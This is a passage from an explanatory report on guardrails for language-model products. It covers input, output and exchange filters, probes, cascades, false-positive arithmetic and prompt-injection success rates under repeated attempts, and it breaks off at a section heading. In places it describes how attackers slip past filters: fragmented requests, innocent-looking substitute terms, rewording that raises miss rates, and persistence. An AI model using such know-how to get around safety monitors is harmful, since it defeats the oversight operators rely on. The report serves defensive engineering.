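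By the time a filter checks the finished answer, the company has already paid for it and the user has waited for it. The filter may also lack context. "Yes, two coats are enough" is good advice for a bookshelf but may be dangerous for a cot, and a filter that reads only the answer can't distinguish the two cases. Attackers can create this ambiguity on purpose. In tests by Anthropic's researchers, some attackers got the model to answer in substitute terms that looked innocent without the question.

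### Reading the question and the answer together

To close both gaps, the researchers replaced their input filter with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the question and the answer together. It first checks the user's message alone. Then, as the model generates its answer, it checks each new batch of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes and generates, in the context of the whole conversation. It can therefore detect that the two coats of varnish are for a cot. If it misses a request that arrived in fragments, it can still catch the request in the answer, where the model often reassembles the fragments.

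In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the researchers ran their existing input filter on whole exchanges instead of training a new filter. The paper reports that testers then found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt. The new arrangement used about 50 per cent more compute than the old pair of filters, because a larger model processed the answers.

Even an exchange classifier receives only the conversation as input. If the assistant puts the wrong customer's home address in a letter, the question and the answer may both look correct. Catching that mistake requires a filter that can look up the address in the customer database.

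### Before the model, or alongside it

An input filter can finish before the model starts, or the program can start both together and cancel the answer if the filter objects. In simplified code, the two arrangements look like this:

```
FILTER FIRST
  if input_filter(message) is BLOCK:
      return refusal
  answer = model(message)

FILTER ALONGSIDE
  start input_filter(message) and model(message)
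  wait for the filter's verdict
  if the verdict is BLOCK:
      cancel the model
      return refusal
  answer = wait for the model

IN BOTH CASES
  if output_filter(answer) is BLOCK:
      return refusal
  return answer
```

Suppose the input filter takes 0.3 seconds, the model 2 seconds and the output filter 0.4 seconds. These times are only illustrative.

| Arrangement | Wait for a permitted answer | Wait for a refusal by the input filter | Model time wasted on that refusal |
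|---|---|---|---|
| Filter first | 0.3 + 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.7 s | 0.3 s | none |
| Filter alongside | 2.0 + 0.4 = 2.4 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |

Running the input filter alongside the model adds no delay as long as the filter finishes before the model does. If the filter took 3 seconds, the company would have to hold the finished answer until the filter was done, and it would still pay in full for every answer that the filter then blocked.

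NeMo offers this arrangement as an experimental feature called "speculative generation". NVIDIA gives the example of an application in which 2 per cent of requests are unsafe. The other 98 per cent get faster answers, and the company running the application pays for the discarded answers to the unsafe 2 per cent. With the times above, the waste would be small. Out of 1,000 requests, the model would waste 0.3 seconds on each of the 20 unsafe ones, or 6 seconds in total, and spend 1,960 seconds on the other 980. This assumes that cancelling a request stops both the computation and the charges for it.

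OpenAI's sample program for the pet assistant is meant to work like this too, but it doesn't. In its printed log for a question about horses, the filter finishes before the model starts, and the program reports the block only after the model has written its whole answer. The program mistakenly halts everything else while it waits for each reply, so the two requests never overlap. With the times above, a refusal would take 2.3 seconds instead of 0.3, and the company would also pay for the whole answer.

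Running the filter alongside the model is riskier when the model can take actions. Input filters in OpenAI's agent toolkit run this way by default, and OpenAI warns that the model may already have run tools by the time the filter flags the input. If the mail assistant sends a message before the filter finishes, cancelling the model won't undo that. OpenAI recommends letting the filter finish before the model starts in such cases.

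Input filters that change the text also have to finish before the model runs, since there is little point in masking a phone number the model has already received. OpenAI's separate guardrails library has a "preflight" stage before the model for tasks such as masking personal data, while jailbreak detection runs alongside the model. NVIDIA advises against running input filters in parallel with one another if any of them alters the message, because the result can depend on which one finishes first.

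Filter delays add up when an agent calls its model more than once. The mail assistant calls its model three times to answer the supplier, once to search the mailbox, once to write the letter and once to write the closing line. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* describes a setup in which NeMo's input filters run before every model call and its output filters run after it. With the times above, filters that run one after another would add 0.7 seconds to each call, or 2.1 seconds in total.

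Another way to save money is to put a cheap filter in front of an expensive one. Anthropic's researchers had a small filter check every exchange and pass only the suspicious ones to a larger filter. Many false positives from the small filter were acceptable because they led to a second check rather than a refusal. In one version, the small filter cost about a third as much as the larger one and passed on about a tenth of the traffic, so the pair cost roughly 1/3 + 1/10 = 0.43 times as much as running the larger filter on everything. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a later version in which the first check uses the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. A company that only rents a model usually can't access these activations.

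### Filtering an answer while the model writes it

Chatbots usually stream their answers, displaying the text as the model produces it. An output filter that waits for the finished answer prevents streaming, so many systems check the answer in pieces.

By default, NeMo collects output in pieces of 200 tokens. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes two options for developers. The program can show each piece before checking it, which is the default, or hold it back until it passes. If the filter blocks a piece that the user has already seen, the program stops the answer with an error message but does not remove the text.

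Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second, the answer is 600 tokens long, and the filter needs 0.3 seconds for each piece. The user would wait more than 12 seconds for a finished and checked answer. If the program holds back each 200-token piece until it is checked, the first text appears after 4.3 seconds, 4 for writing the piece and 0.3 for checking it. Showing each piece before checking it saves only the 0.3 seconds, because the program still has to collect the whole piece, so there is little reason to accept that default with a filter this fast. Reducing the piece to 50 tokens would help much more, because the first checked text would appear after 1.3 seconds, but the filter would run twelve times instead of three.

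Cutting an answer into pieces can also hide a problem that spans two of them. NeMo therefore includes the last 50 tokens of the previous piece in each check, which is usually enough to complete a sentence. But if a customer's name is at token 100 and her address is at token 300, neither check contains both, because the first covers tokens 1 to 200 and the second covers tokens 151 to 400. An exchange classifier avoids this by reading the whole conversation each time.

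A filter that checks an unfinished answer can also flag it too early, because a word that looks suspicious may turn out to be harmless two sentences later. For one of their filters, Anthropic's researchers average the scores over a run of consecutive tokens during training, so that one odd token doesn't get the whole answer flagged.

Tool calls need stricter treatment than text. When NeMo streams an answer, it shows text as it arrives but holds back each tool call until the call is complete and has passed its check. Speculative generation doesn't work with streaming, so NeMo goes back to running the input filter before it generates the answer.

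### What happens after a hit

Blocking is the simplest response. NeMo's experimental engine replaces the answer with "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that." An honest employee can't tell from this message what to change, but an attacker also learns little from it.

Redaction removes only the offending part of the text, such as an account number. OpenAI mentions filters that go further and rewrite an answer when it breaks a company's guidelines. Rewriting suits a rude reply better than a price quotation, where a changed word could alter what the company has promised.

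The program can also report the problem to the model, which can then try again. OpenAI's sample check for secret keys, for example, blocks the tool call and sends the model the message "Remove secrets before calling this tool." Similarly, the program can ask a user to clarify a request, or it can suggest a different question.

For consequential actions, the program can ask a person to decide. OpenAI describes how this works in its agent toolkit:

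1. The model proposes an action, such as cancelling an order, and the program records it instead of carrying it out.
2. The program saves the state of the run.
3. A person approves or rejects the action.
4. The program resumes the same run from where it stopped, even if the decision took until the next morning.

Employee approval works well for an occasional large refund, but an employee who had to approve two hundred routine letters a day might soon stop reading them. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to "fail closed", which means refusing the action if the review times out or is unavailable.

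The same choice arises when an automatic filter crashes or returns something unreadable. Failing closed makes the assistant unavailable until someone repairs the filter, while failing open leaves it unprotected. Some software has failed open by mistake. Before version 0.24.0 of NeMo, its experimental engine could count an unreadable reply from a content filter as a pass, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, which list 0.24.1 as the current version. A misspelled setting can still turn off the engine's tool checks, with only a warning in the log.

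A filter also works only if the code acts on its verdict correctly. One sample in OpenAI's toolkit manual is meant to block requests for help with mathematics homework, but its condition is reversed, so it lets those requests through and blocks everything else. The furniture maker should therefore test the whole program, not just the filter, with messages that it ought to block.

### Passing the request to another model

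When a filter on one of Anthropic's recent models declines a request, a different and often less capable model can answer it instead. Anthropic calls this "fallback". Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists six models with such filters, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

Suppose the furniture maker's IT specialist asks Claude Fable 5 to explain how a malicious attachment works so she can warn her colleagues. The filter might flag the request under "cyber", a category that Anthropic says harmless security work can also trigger. Her program would then receive a refusal naming the category, unless fallback is switched on. In that case, Anthropic's servers send the same request to the model Anthropic recommends for that category, and she gets an answer labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The developer can also choose up to three fallback models from a permitted list.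 Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) listed only Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback for Fable 5 in the documentation for its testing software.

The reason for fallback is that a request too risky for a very capable model may be acceptable for a weaker one. Anthropic therefore sets safeguards for each model and category according to what the model can do. If every model on the fallback list declines, the refusal stands. Some categories have no recommended fallback, such as "reasoning_extraction", which covers attempts to make a model write out its internal reasoning. Another category, "frontier_llm", covers help with building competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict, so that filter seems to protect Anthropic's business rather than safety.

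How the second model takes over from the first depends on when the filter triggers and whether the answer is being streamed. If the filter triggers before the first model has written anything, the user waits through the declined attempt and then gets the second model's answer. If it triggers partway through a streamed answer, the second model continues from the text already on the screen. If the answer isn't being streamed, the second model starts over without seeing the partial answer.

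Fallback reduces the harm from a false positive, but one false positive can still affect later questions. For about an hour afterward, Anthropic's servers usually send requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model, to avoid paying for attempts that the filter would probably decline. The IT specialist might then get a weaker model's answer to a question about spreadsheets. Developers who monitor only errors can also miss refusals, because the servers return them as normal responses.

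Anthropic normally doesn't charge for a refusal that comes before any output. It does charge in the biology, competing-model and reasoning categories, where it says it measures few false positives, because charging makes large-scale attempts to get around the filters more expensive. If a refusal comes partway through an answer, the customer always pays for the input and the text already written.

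### Slack's settings

Slack, the workplace messaging service, publishes a list of guardrails for its AI features. They include content safety filters, web address checks to prevent phishing, output format checks, and thresholds meant to prevent made-up answers. Slack also lists safety instructions in the prompt and "context engineering", its term for arranging the model's context to reduce the risk of prompt injection. Under this report's definition, these last two aren't guardrails because they can't stop anything if the model doesn't follow them.

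Slack may change or block both requests and responses, and often redirects the user. If an employee asks Slackbot, the built-in assistant, who their least productive colleague is, Slackbot replies that it can't answer and may suggest another question.

Administrators can adjust only the content safety filters, which apply to Slackbot, search and automated workflow creation. The "Default" setting is meant to block prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity. "Maximum" is meant to also block profiling of individual employees, including their performance and legally protected characteristics. The question about the least productive colleague seems to fall under "Maximum", but the model could refuse to answer at any setting because of its training or the instructions in the prompt.

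The third setting, "None", turns off the adjustable filters but leaves all other protections on, including the check on web addresses. Slack lets administrators change the settings partly so that the filters don't block legitimate work, such as a search for security information. An administrator who chooses "None" for that reason also turns off the filter against prompt attacks, because the same setting controls it and the filters for hate speech and sexual content.

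## How a filter reaches a verdict and how often it errs

The fastest filters compare characters and finish in a fraction of a millisecond. The slowest are language models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which can take more than four seconds. The slower methods usually handle ambiguous text better, but all filters make mistakes. How much those mistakes matter depends on how many requests arrive, what share of them is forbidden, and whether the sender can try again.

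### Pattern rules

A pattern rule compares the characters of a message with a list or template and returns "match" or "no match". Suppose the furniture maker wants to keep customers' home addresses from reaching other customers. Its rule might block any outgoing letter that contains a number followed by one or two capitalised words and then "Street", "Road" or "Lane". The rule takes very little computation and always gives the same verdict on the same letter, and anyone can read it to find out why it blocked a letter.

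This rule catches "14 Mill Lane" but misses "the white house opposite the church". It also blocks every letter with the company's own address in the footer. The developer can add an exception for the footer. Mrs Bell's address is harder to handle, because the haulier needs it to deliver her wardrobe and another customer must not have it, but the text of the address is the same in both letters. Das and Fioretto (2026) make this objection in *NeuroFilter* to every filter that looks for personal data by its form. In their example, an insurance agent handling a claim needs a patient's policy details but should not get information meant for the patient's doctor.

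### Small trained classifiers

A small trained classifier converts a message into numbers and calculates a score between 0 and 1. In the simplest kind, each number x records whether a certain phrase occurs (1) or not (0), and the program computes:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

During training, a program adjusts the weights w and the starting value b until the scores fit thousands of messages that people have labelled as permitted or forbidden.

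Suppose the furniture maker trains such a classifier to detect fraudulent supplier email. Training sets b to −4 and gives "invoice" a weight of 1.5, "attached" a weight of 1 and "new bank account" a weight of 3.5. An email with only the first two terms has z = −1.5 and a score of 0.18. If it also mentions a new bank account, z rises to 2 and the score to 0.88, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks it.

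The classifier will therefore block a message from an honest supplier who has changed banks, and it will pass one from a fraudster who writes "please use the details below from now on". Larger classifiers use a neural network that considers word order, which reduces both kinds of mistake, but they are still unreliable on text that differs much from their training examples.

### Guard models with a written policy

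A guard model processes a written policy and a conversation in one pass and predicts the next word, as any language model does. It is trained to answer with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", often followed by the category of harm. The program can also use the probability the model assigns to "unsafe" as a score.

Meta's Llama Guard (2023) was an early guard model of this kind and is now mainly of historical interest. Its current successors include Meta's Llama Guard 4, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning. Llama Guard 4 is a cut-down version of a larger Llama model and has 12 billion parameters. NVIDIA's model can also reason before it answers.

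A company can change a written policy by editing a paragraph, without training anything, but the guard model may not follow the policy closely. Das and Fioretto gave Llama Guard 4 written instructions on which details an insurance agent may obtain. In their test of single messages, it flagged every attack but also 75.69 per cent of the legitimate requests. They attribute this to its training on general notions of harm, which don't cover who is entitled to which information.

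A general-purpose model can also act as a filter if the developer gives it a suitable prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several of Google's Gemini models detected requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of ordinary short requests and missed 8.6 per cent of short attack requests. The larger and more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.0 per cent, but wrongly flagged fewer harmless questions about security. The researchers tried eight other prompts and found no significant improvement, so rewording the prompt does not always make a guard model more accurate.

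### Guard models that reason first

Some guard models write out their reasoning before they give a label. GuardReasoner, for example, works through step by step whether the request is harmful and whether the answer is. This helps with requests that sound alarming but have an innocent purpose, or the reverse. It also makes the verdict slower, because a language model generates text one token at a time.

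Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, tried to keep the benefit without the writing. Their guard model, CoLaGuard, reasons in "latent" steps. Normally, a language model picks a word and takes that word as its next input. In a latent step, it takes its own internal state, a long list of numbers, as the next input and writes nothing. The researchers trained the model to do this gradually:

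1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on 127,000 examples. Each contained a conversation, a written argument divided into steps, and the correct labels.
2. They deleted the first step of each argument, put a latent step in its place, and trained the model to produce the rest of the argument and the labels.
3. They replaced further steps in the same way, up to six. About 80 per cent of the arguments had no more than six steps.
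4. They deleted whatever text remained in the longer arguments, so that the model went straight from six latent steps to the labels.

A language model is trained to take words as input, not its own internal state, and feeding the state back unchanged works less well. In CoLaGuard, each latent input is therefore 0.6 times the internal state plus 0.4 times an average of the likely next words, and a small additional network then adapts the result.

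The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines both kinds of error:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of forbidden items the filter catches, FP the number of permitted items it wrongly flags, and FN the number of forbidden items it misses. A perfect filter scores 100 per cent. F1 was calculated on five collections of user requests and five of model answers, and the results were averaged.

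| Guard model (8 billion parameters) | Average F1 | Time per verdict | Tokens written per verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.55% | 111 ms | 3.7 |
| GuardReasoner | 83.77% | 4,408 ms | 289.4 |
| CoLaGuard | 83.78% | 342 ms | 12.9 |

CoLaGuard is thus as accurate as GuardReasoner on these tests and almost 13 times as fast, though still three times as slow as Llama Guard 3. This comparison with GuardReasoner is fairly convincing, because both models learned from the same data. (The researchers used a version of GuardReasoner without its final round of training on hard examples.)

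The lead over Llama Guard 3 is harder to interpret. Llama Guard 3 did better on three of the five collections of user requests, and lost mainly on the others. The training data for CoLaGuard and GuardReasoner also came from four collections that supplied some of the tests, which may have given them an advantage. Most of the lead doesn't depend on the latent steps, since CoLaGuard still scored 80.92 per cent when run without them.

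Sai and colleagues did not test CoLaGuard against adaptive attackers or in languages other than English. CoLaGuard also outputs only a label, so errors it picked up in training may be harder to find than GuardReasoner's. If GuardReasoner wrongly blocks a customer's question about varnish, an employee can read the reasoning it wrote and see where it went wrong.

### Probes that read the main model's activations

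A probe takes the activations that the main model has already computed while processing a message, multiplies them by learned weights and converts the sum into a score, as the small classifier does with phrases. Because it reuses the main model's work, the probe adds very little computation. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

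Probes are therefore among the filters that need the least compute, but they require access to the model's activations, so they are mainly available to companies that build models and anyone who runs an open one. Kramár and colleagues report that Google has used their findings to put probes against cyberattacks into its public Gemini products.

Long inputs are a typical weakness of probes. The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average, which dilutes a short harmful passage. Suppose that in a message of 1,000 tokens, 10 harmful tokens score +5 each and the other 990 score −1 each. The average is −0.94, so a probe that blocks anything above 0 lets the message pass. Using the highest score instead avoids this dilution, but it can block a long harmless document because any one of its many tokens might score above 0.

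Kramár and colleagues measured both effects on inputs of up to a million tokens, mostly computer code. Their preferred design takes a weighted average of the scores in each run of ten tokens, then uses the highest average.

| How the probe combines its scores | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Highest single tokens | 0.4% | 7.76% |
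| Highest average over ten tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |

Another version of the highest-token design missed no long attacks but flagged 82 per cent of ordinary requests. Training an averaging probe on long inputs also worked well, but the training cost was 22 times as high.

### NeuroFilter

NeuroFilter is a set of probes for the narrower task of detecting whether a user is trying to get private information that their role doesn't entitle them to. For single messages, Das and Fioretto take the main model's activation a at the last token of the message and calculate how far it points in a learned direction w. The filter blocks the message if the result reaches the threshold.

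A patient attacker can spread the attempt over many harmless-looking messages. For conversations, the researchers therefore look at how the activations change from one turn to the next, which they call "activation velocity", and add up the changes in the direction w:

vₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁

Cₜ = v₁·w + v₂·w + … + vₜ·w

The intermediate activations cancel in the sum, so Cₜ equals (aₜ − a₀)·w. It measures how far the conversation has moved the model along w from its starting state, regardless of the route. Many small steps in the same direction therefore count as much as one large step with the same total.

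On single messages to an insurance assistant, NeuroFilter caught every attack and flagged no legitimate requests. In conversations of 20 turns, it missed no attacks, whereas Llama Guard 4 missed 65 per cent of them and flagged every legitimate conversation. NeuroFilter added 0.063 milliseconds per turn, compared with 379 for Llama Guard 4. NeuroFilter was slightly slower when it blocked something (632 milliseconds against 549), because it reads the main model's activations, which don't exist until that model has processed the message.

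The evidence for conversations is thinner than these figures suggest. The main experiment used 80 artificial conversations, 40 for training and 40 for testing. If 20 of the test conversations were attacks, a filter could catch all of them and still have a true miss rate of up to about 14 per cent. *NeuroFilter* also reports a false positive rate of 0.05 per cent, which is impossible here because one false positive in 40 conversations would be 2.5 per cent. The figure may be a fraction, 0.05, which would mean one conversation in 20. A larger test used 450 legitimate conversations and 450 attacks split into harmless-looking parts. Accuracy passed 80 per cent after three turns and peaked above 90 per cent.

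A probe of this kind also works only for the situation it learned. The direction for insurance had almost nothing in common with the direction for scheduling appointments, even in the same model. A probe trained on harmful requests in general never exceeded 65 per cent accuracy on the insurance data, where guessing gives 50. Fine-tuning the main model also made many of the probes worse. Retraining a probe takes little compute, but somebody has to notice the need for it and collect the examples.

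### Cascades

Engineers call it a cascade when a cheap filter decides which items a dearer one reads. Kramár and colleagues use a probe with two thresholds:

- If the score is at or below the lower threshold, the request passes.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system blocks the request.
- If the score lies in between, a language model decides.

The average cost per request is c₁ + q·c₂, where c₁ is the cost of the cheap filter, c₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and q is the share of requests that fall in between and go to the expensive filter. With a probe, c₁ is close to zero, so the cost depends almost entirely on q. Sending about 8 per cent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone. One version beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, the margins of error overlap widely, so the saving is much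 more certain than the gain in accuracy.

Anthropic's production system sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic from a probe to a guard model. For that traffic, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the guard model's. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of the company's single exchange classifier. Part of the saving came from an updated classifier with a more efficient setup, which had already cut computation by a factor of three without the cascade.

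In a cascade, the first filter uses less compute than the second, but attacks it misses never reach the second. Suppose the first filter flags 98 per cent of attacks and the second catches 95 per cent of those. Together they catch 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1 per cent, less than the second would catch alone. Developers therefore set a low threshold for flagging at the first stage. For an earlier version with two guard models, Anthropic chose a threshold that flagged the vast majority of known attacks.

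OpenAI's system for detecting biological risks, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes briefly, has an easier first stage. The first filter checks only whether a conversation is about biology, and a second filter then checks for danger.

### Why most flagged requests can be legitimate

Forbidden requests are rare in most products, which greatly affects how far a filter's verdict can be trusted. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are forbidden. Its filter catches 95 per cent of the forbidden requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

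| | Forbidden | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Passed | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged requests, or 8.7 per cent, are forbidden. The filter wrongly flags just 1 per cent of permitted requests, but there are so many permitted requests that these errors far outnumber the forbidden ones.

A filter that caught all 1,000 attacks would raise the share of flagged requests that are attacks to only 9.1 per cent. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent leaves 999 false positives and raises the share to 950 out of 1,949, or 48.7 per cent. Developers therefore work hard for even small reductions in the false positive rate. After several changes to reduce false positives, the system in *Constitutional Classifiers* still raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations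 in a sample of 5,000. The production system of 2026 flagged 0.05 per cent of requests, or 500 in a million, and some of those were presumably forbidden.

The share of flags that are correct matters most when the company decides how to respond to them. At 8.7 per cent, asking the user to rephrase may be reasonable, but closing every flagged account would punish about ten innocent customers for each guilty one.

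Rare attacks also make F1 scores misleading. On a test with 1,000 forbidden and 1,000 permitted items, the filter in the example would have 950 true positives, 10 false positives and 50 false negatives, which gives an F1 of 96.9 per cent. On the million requests, its error rates are the same but its F1 is 15.9 per cent. To predict how a guard model will behave, a buyer needs its false positive rate on traffic like the buyer's own, which a published F1 doesn't provide.

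### Where to set the threshold

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an item is forbidden, c_FP the cost of a false positive and c_FN the cost of a false negative. Blocking the item costs (1 − p) × c_FP on average, because it does damage only if the item was permitted. Passing it costs p × c_FN. Blocking is cheaper when:

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

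If both mistakes cost the same, the filter should block whatever is more likely than not to be forbidden. Suppose instead that wrongly blocking a letter costs the furniture maker €5 in staff time and leaking an address costs €495. The filter should then block any letter whose chance of leaking an address is above 5 / (5 + 495), or 1 per cent, even if the letter is 98 per cent likely to be harmless. If a leak costs only €20, the threshold rises to 5 / (5 + 20), or 20 per cent.

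The rule works only if the filter's score is a real probability, and often it isn't. If a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of forbidden and permitted items, a score of 0.9 may mean that the odds of an item being forbidden are 9 to 1 in the training data. If only one item in 1,000 is forbidden in actual use, the odds for the same score are 999 times lower, and the probability is about 0.9 per cent. A developer can correct for this by checking what share of real items with a given score turned out to be forbidden.

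Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by a related method. They gave the false positive rate on ordinary requests ten times as much weight as the miss rate, and treated false positives on security questions much more leniently. Because ordinary requests are far more common than attacks, a single missed attack can still count for more than a single false alarm under these weights. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, it counts for about 100 times as much.

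All of this assumes that future items resemble past ones. An attacker who chooses the input can break that assumption, and then the worst case matters more than the average. Suppose that one in 500 past letters with a certain score was forbidden, so p is 0.2 per cent and the filter passes such letters. An attacker who finds a wording that gets this score will use it for every theft. The true probability for letters with that wording is now close to 100 per cent, but the filter still uses 0.2 per cent. Lowering the threshold only makes the attacker look for another wording. The attacker can also choose the most valuable target, so the average damage from past leaks is no guide to c_FN either.

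A filter's error rate can change with the style of attack. The preferred probe of Kramár and colleagues missed 8.6 per cent of short attack requests, but it missed 42.5 per cent at the same threshold after another language model had reworded such requests to disguise them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's miss rate rose from 8.6 to 20.7 per cent. Das and Fioretto found a milder version of the problem. When they set NeuroFilter's threshold on one style of attack, it took up to seven turns to detect every attack in two other styles. Lowering the threshold to zero caught them all within five turns, with slightly more false positives for one model.

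### Stacking filters

If one filter isn't good enough, a company can install several and block whatever any of them flags, but false positives then accumulate. Suppose five filters each wrongly flag 1 per cent of legitimate requests, and their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another. A legitimate request passes all five with probability 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951, so together they block about 4.9 per cent of legitimate requests.

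In return, the stack should miss very few attacks. If each filter misses 5 per cent of attacks and these misses are also independent, all five miss the same attack with probability 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. In practice this figure is almost certainly too low, because developers often train filters on similar data, sometimes starting from the same model, so a wording that gets past one is likely to get past others. If 2 per cent of attacks use a wording that none of the five detects, the stack misses at least 2 per cent of attacks, about 64,000 times as many as the multiplication predicts.

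*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the scores that two guard models and a probe gave to about 7,000 attempts by human testers to get forbidden information. The two guard models' scores were more alike than those of the probe and the larger guard model. Combining the two guard models improved results modestly, while combining the larger one with the probe improved them much more, although all three had learned from similar data. The size of the improvement is probably somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the best mixture using the test data itself, but an equal mixture was almost as good.

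A company that wants a second filter should therefore choose one that works differently from the first, even if it is less accurate on its own. If the furniture maker already uses a guard model, checking addresses against the customer database may help more than adding a second guard model.

Combining the scores before making a decision also keeps false positives down. Another option is to block only when at least two of the five filters agree. If their errors were independent, this would reduce the false positive rate from 4.9 to 0.1 per cent, and the stack would still miss only about one attack in 33,000. That miss rate is no more trustworthy than the one in 3.2 million, because it also assumes independent errors. Shared errors affect legitimate requests too. If all five filters object to the same harmless requests, the simple stack blocks only 1 per cent of harmless requests instead of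 4.9, but the extra filters then contribute very little.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has a chance s of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability s = 0.1 per cent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5 per cent. With 1,000 attempts, it rises to 63 per cent. A filter that stops 99.9 per cent of attacks may therefore offer little protection to a mailbox that anyone can write to for free.

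In published figures, the share of attacks that succeed is easily mistaken for the chance that a persistent attacker succeeds at least once. Anthropic tested Claude for Chrome, its browser assistant, with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. Prompt injections succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, and 1.4 per cent of the time with the company's improved safeguards, which include classifiers that scan web content. Both figures are shares of all attacks. If every attempt had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 76 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic describes even a 1 per cent success rate as a meaningful risk.

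Anthropic has also published attack success rates for repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases, ten attempts in 33.6 per cent and 100 attempts in 63 per cent. For the newer Claude Opus 5, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives 0.2 per cent for one attempt and 2.0 per cent for 15, compared with 0.5 and 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. The rate for the best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, was 16.5 per cent after 15 attempts. Most of this resistance comes from the models' training rather than from filters, but repeated attempts also make an attacker more likely to get past a filter.

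The next table compares these results with what the formula predicts from the success rate of a single attempt.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The reported rates are all lower than the predictions, and the gap is largest at 100 attempts. This is probably because some targets are much easier than others. Suppose that nine out of ten targets are immune and 1 per cent of attempts succeed against the tenth. The average success rate is still 0.1 per cent, as in the first example, but 100 attempts succeed against only 6.3 per cent of targets instead of 9.5. Repeated attempts help only against the tenth target, where 100 attempts give the attacker a 63 per cent chance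 of success. A company can't tell from the average which kind of target it is.

The kind of task also makes a large difference. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. A low rate in one setting is therefore weak evidence about another, and the furniture maker's mail assistant doesn't closely resemble either of these.

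Many failed attacks don't prove that the chance of success is zero. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discusses an assistant built on Opus 4.6 that didn't reveal its secret in 6,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below about 0.05 per cent. An attacker who made 100 more attempts could still have up to a 4.9 per cent chance of success, and an attacker more skilful than the earlier ones could have a much better chance. Willison accepts that the attacks have become much harder but still advises against deploying a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

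## What inspecting text can and cannot guarantee

A long run of failed attacks suggests that a filter is hard to beat, but only a proof could show that it has no holes. In a preprint dated November 2026, Amer and colleagues conclude that whether such a proof is possible depends on the policy. Filters can enforce some policies without error, but for others every filter must make mistakes, however much its developers improve it.

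The results follow from theorems that Gödel, Turing and Rice proved between 1931 and 1953. The researchers worked out which guardrails those theorems affect. Their paper is a first version, written with some help from AI tools, but the proof of the main theorem is short enough to check by hand.

### Six definitions

The argument uses six terms:

- A generator is a program that takes a prompt and a "seed" and always finishes with an output. The seed stands for the random choices that make a language model answer the same question in different ways.
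- A policy is a set of forbidden strings, where a string is any finite sequence of characters. All other strings are permitted.
- A guard is a program that takes a prompt and an output and always returns "block" or "pass". It is the formal counterpart of an output filter, and it may itself be a language model.
- A guard is sound if it blocks every forbidden output of the generator.
- A guard is permissive if it passes every permitted output.
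- A guard is exact if it is both sound and permissive.

A guard can be sound simply by blocking everything, or permissive by passing everything. The furniture maker wants a filter that is both, so that no letter leaks an address and every harmless letter goes out.

The definitions assume that someone has already decided whether each string is forbidden. Real policies are vaguer, which causes further errors that the theorem does not cover.

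### The theorem and its proof

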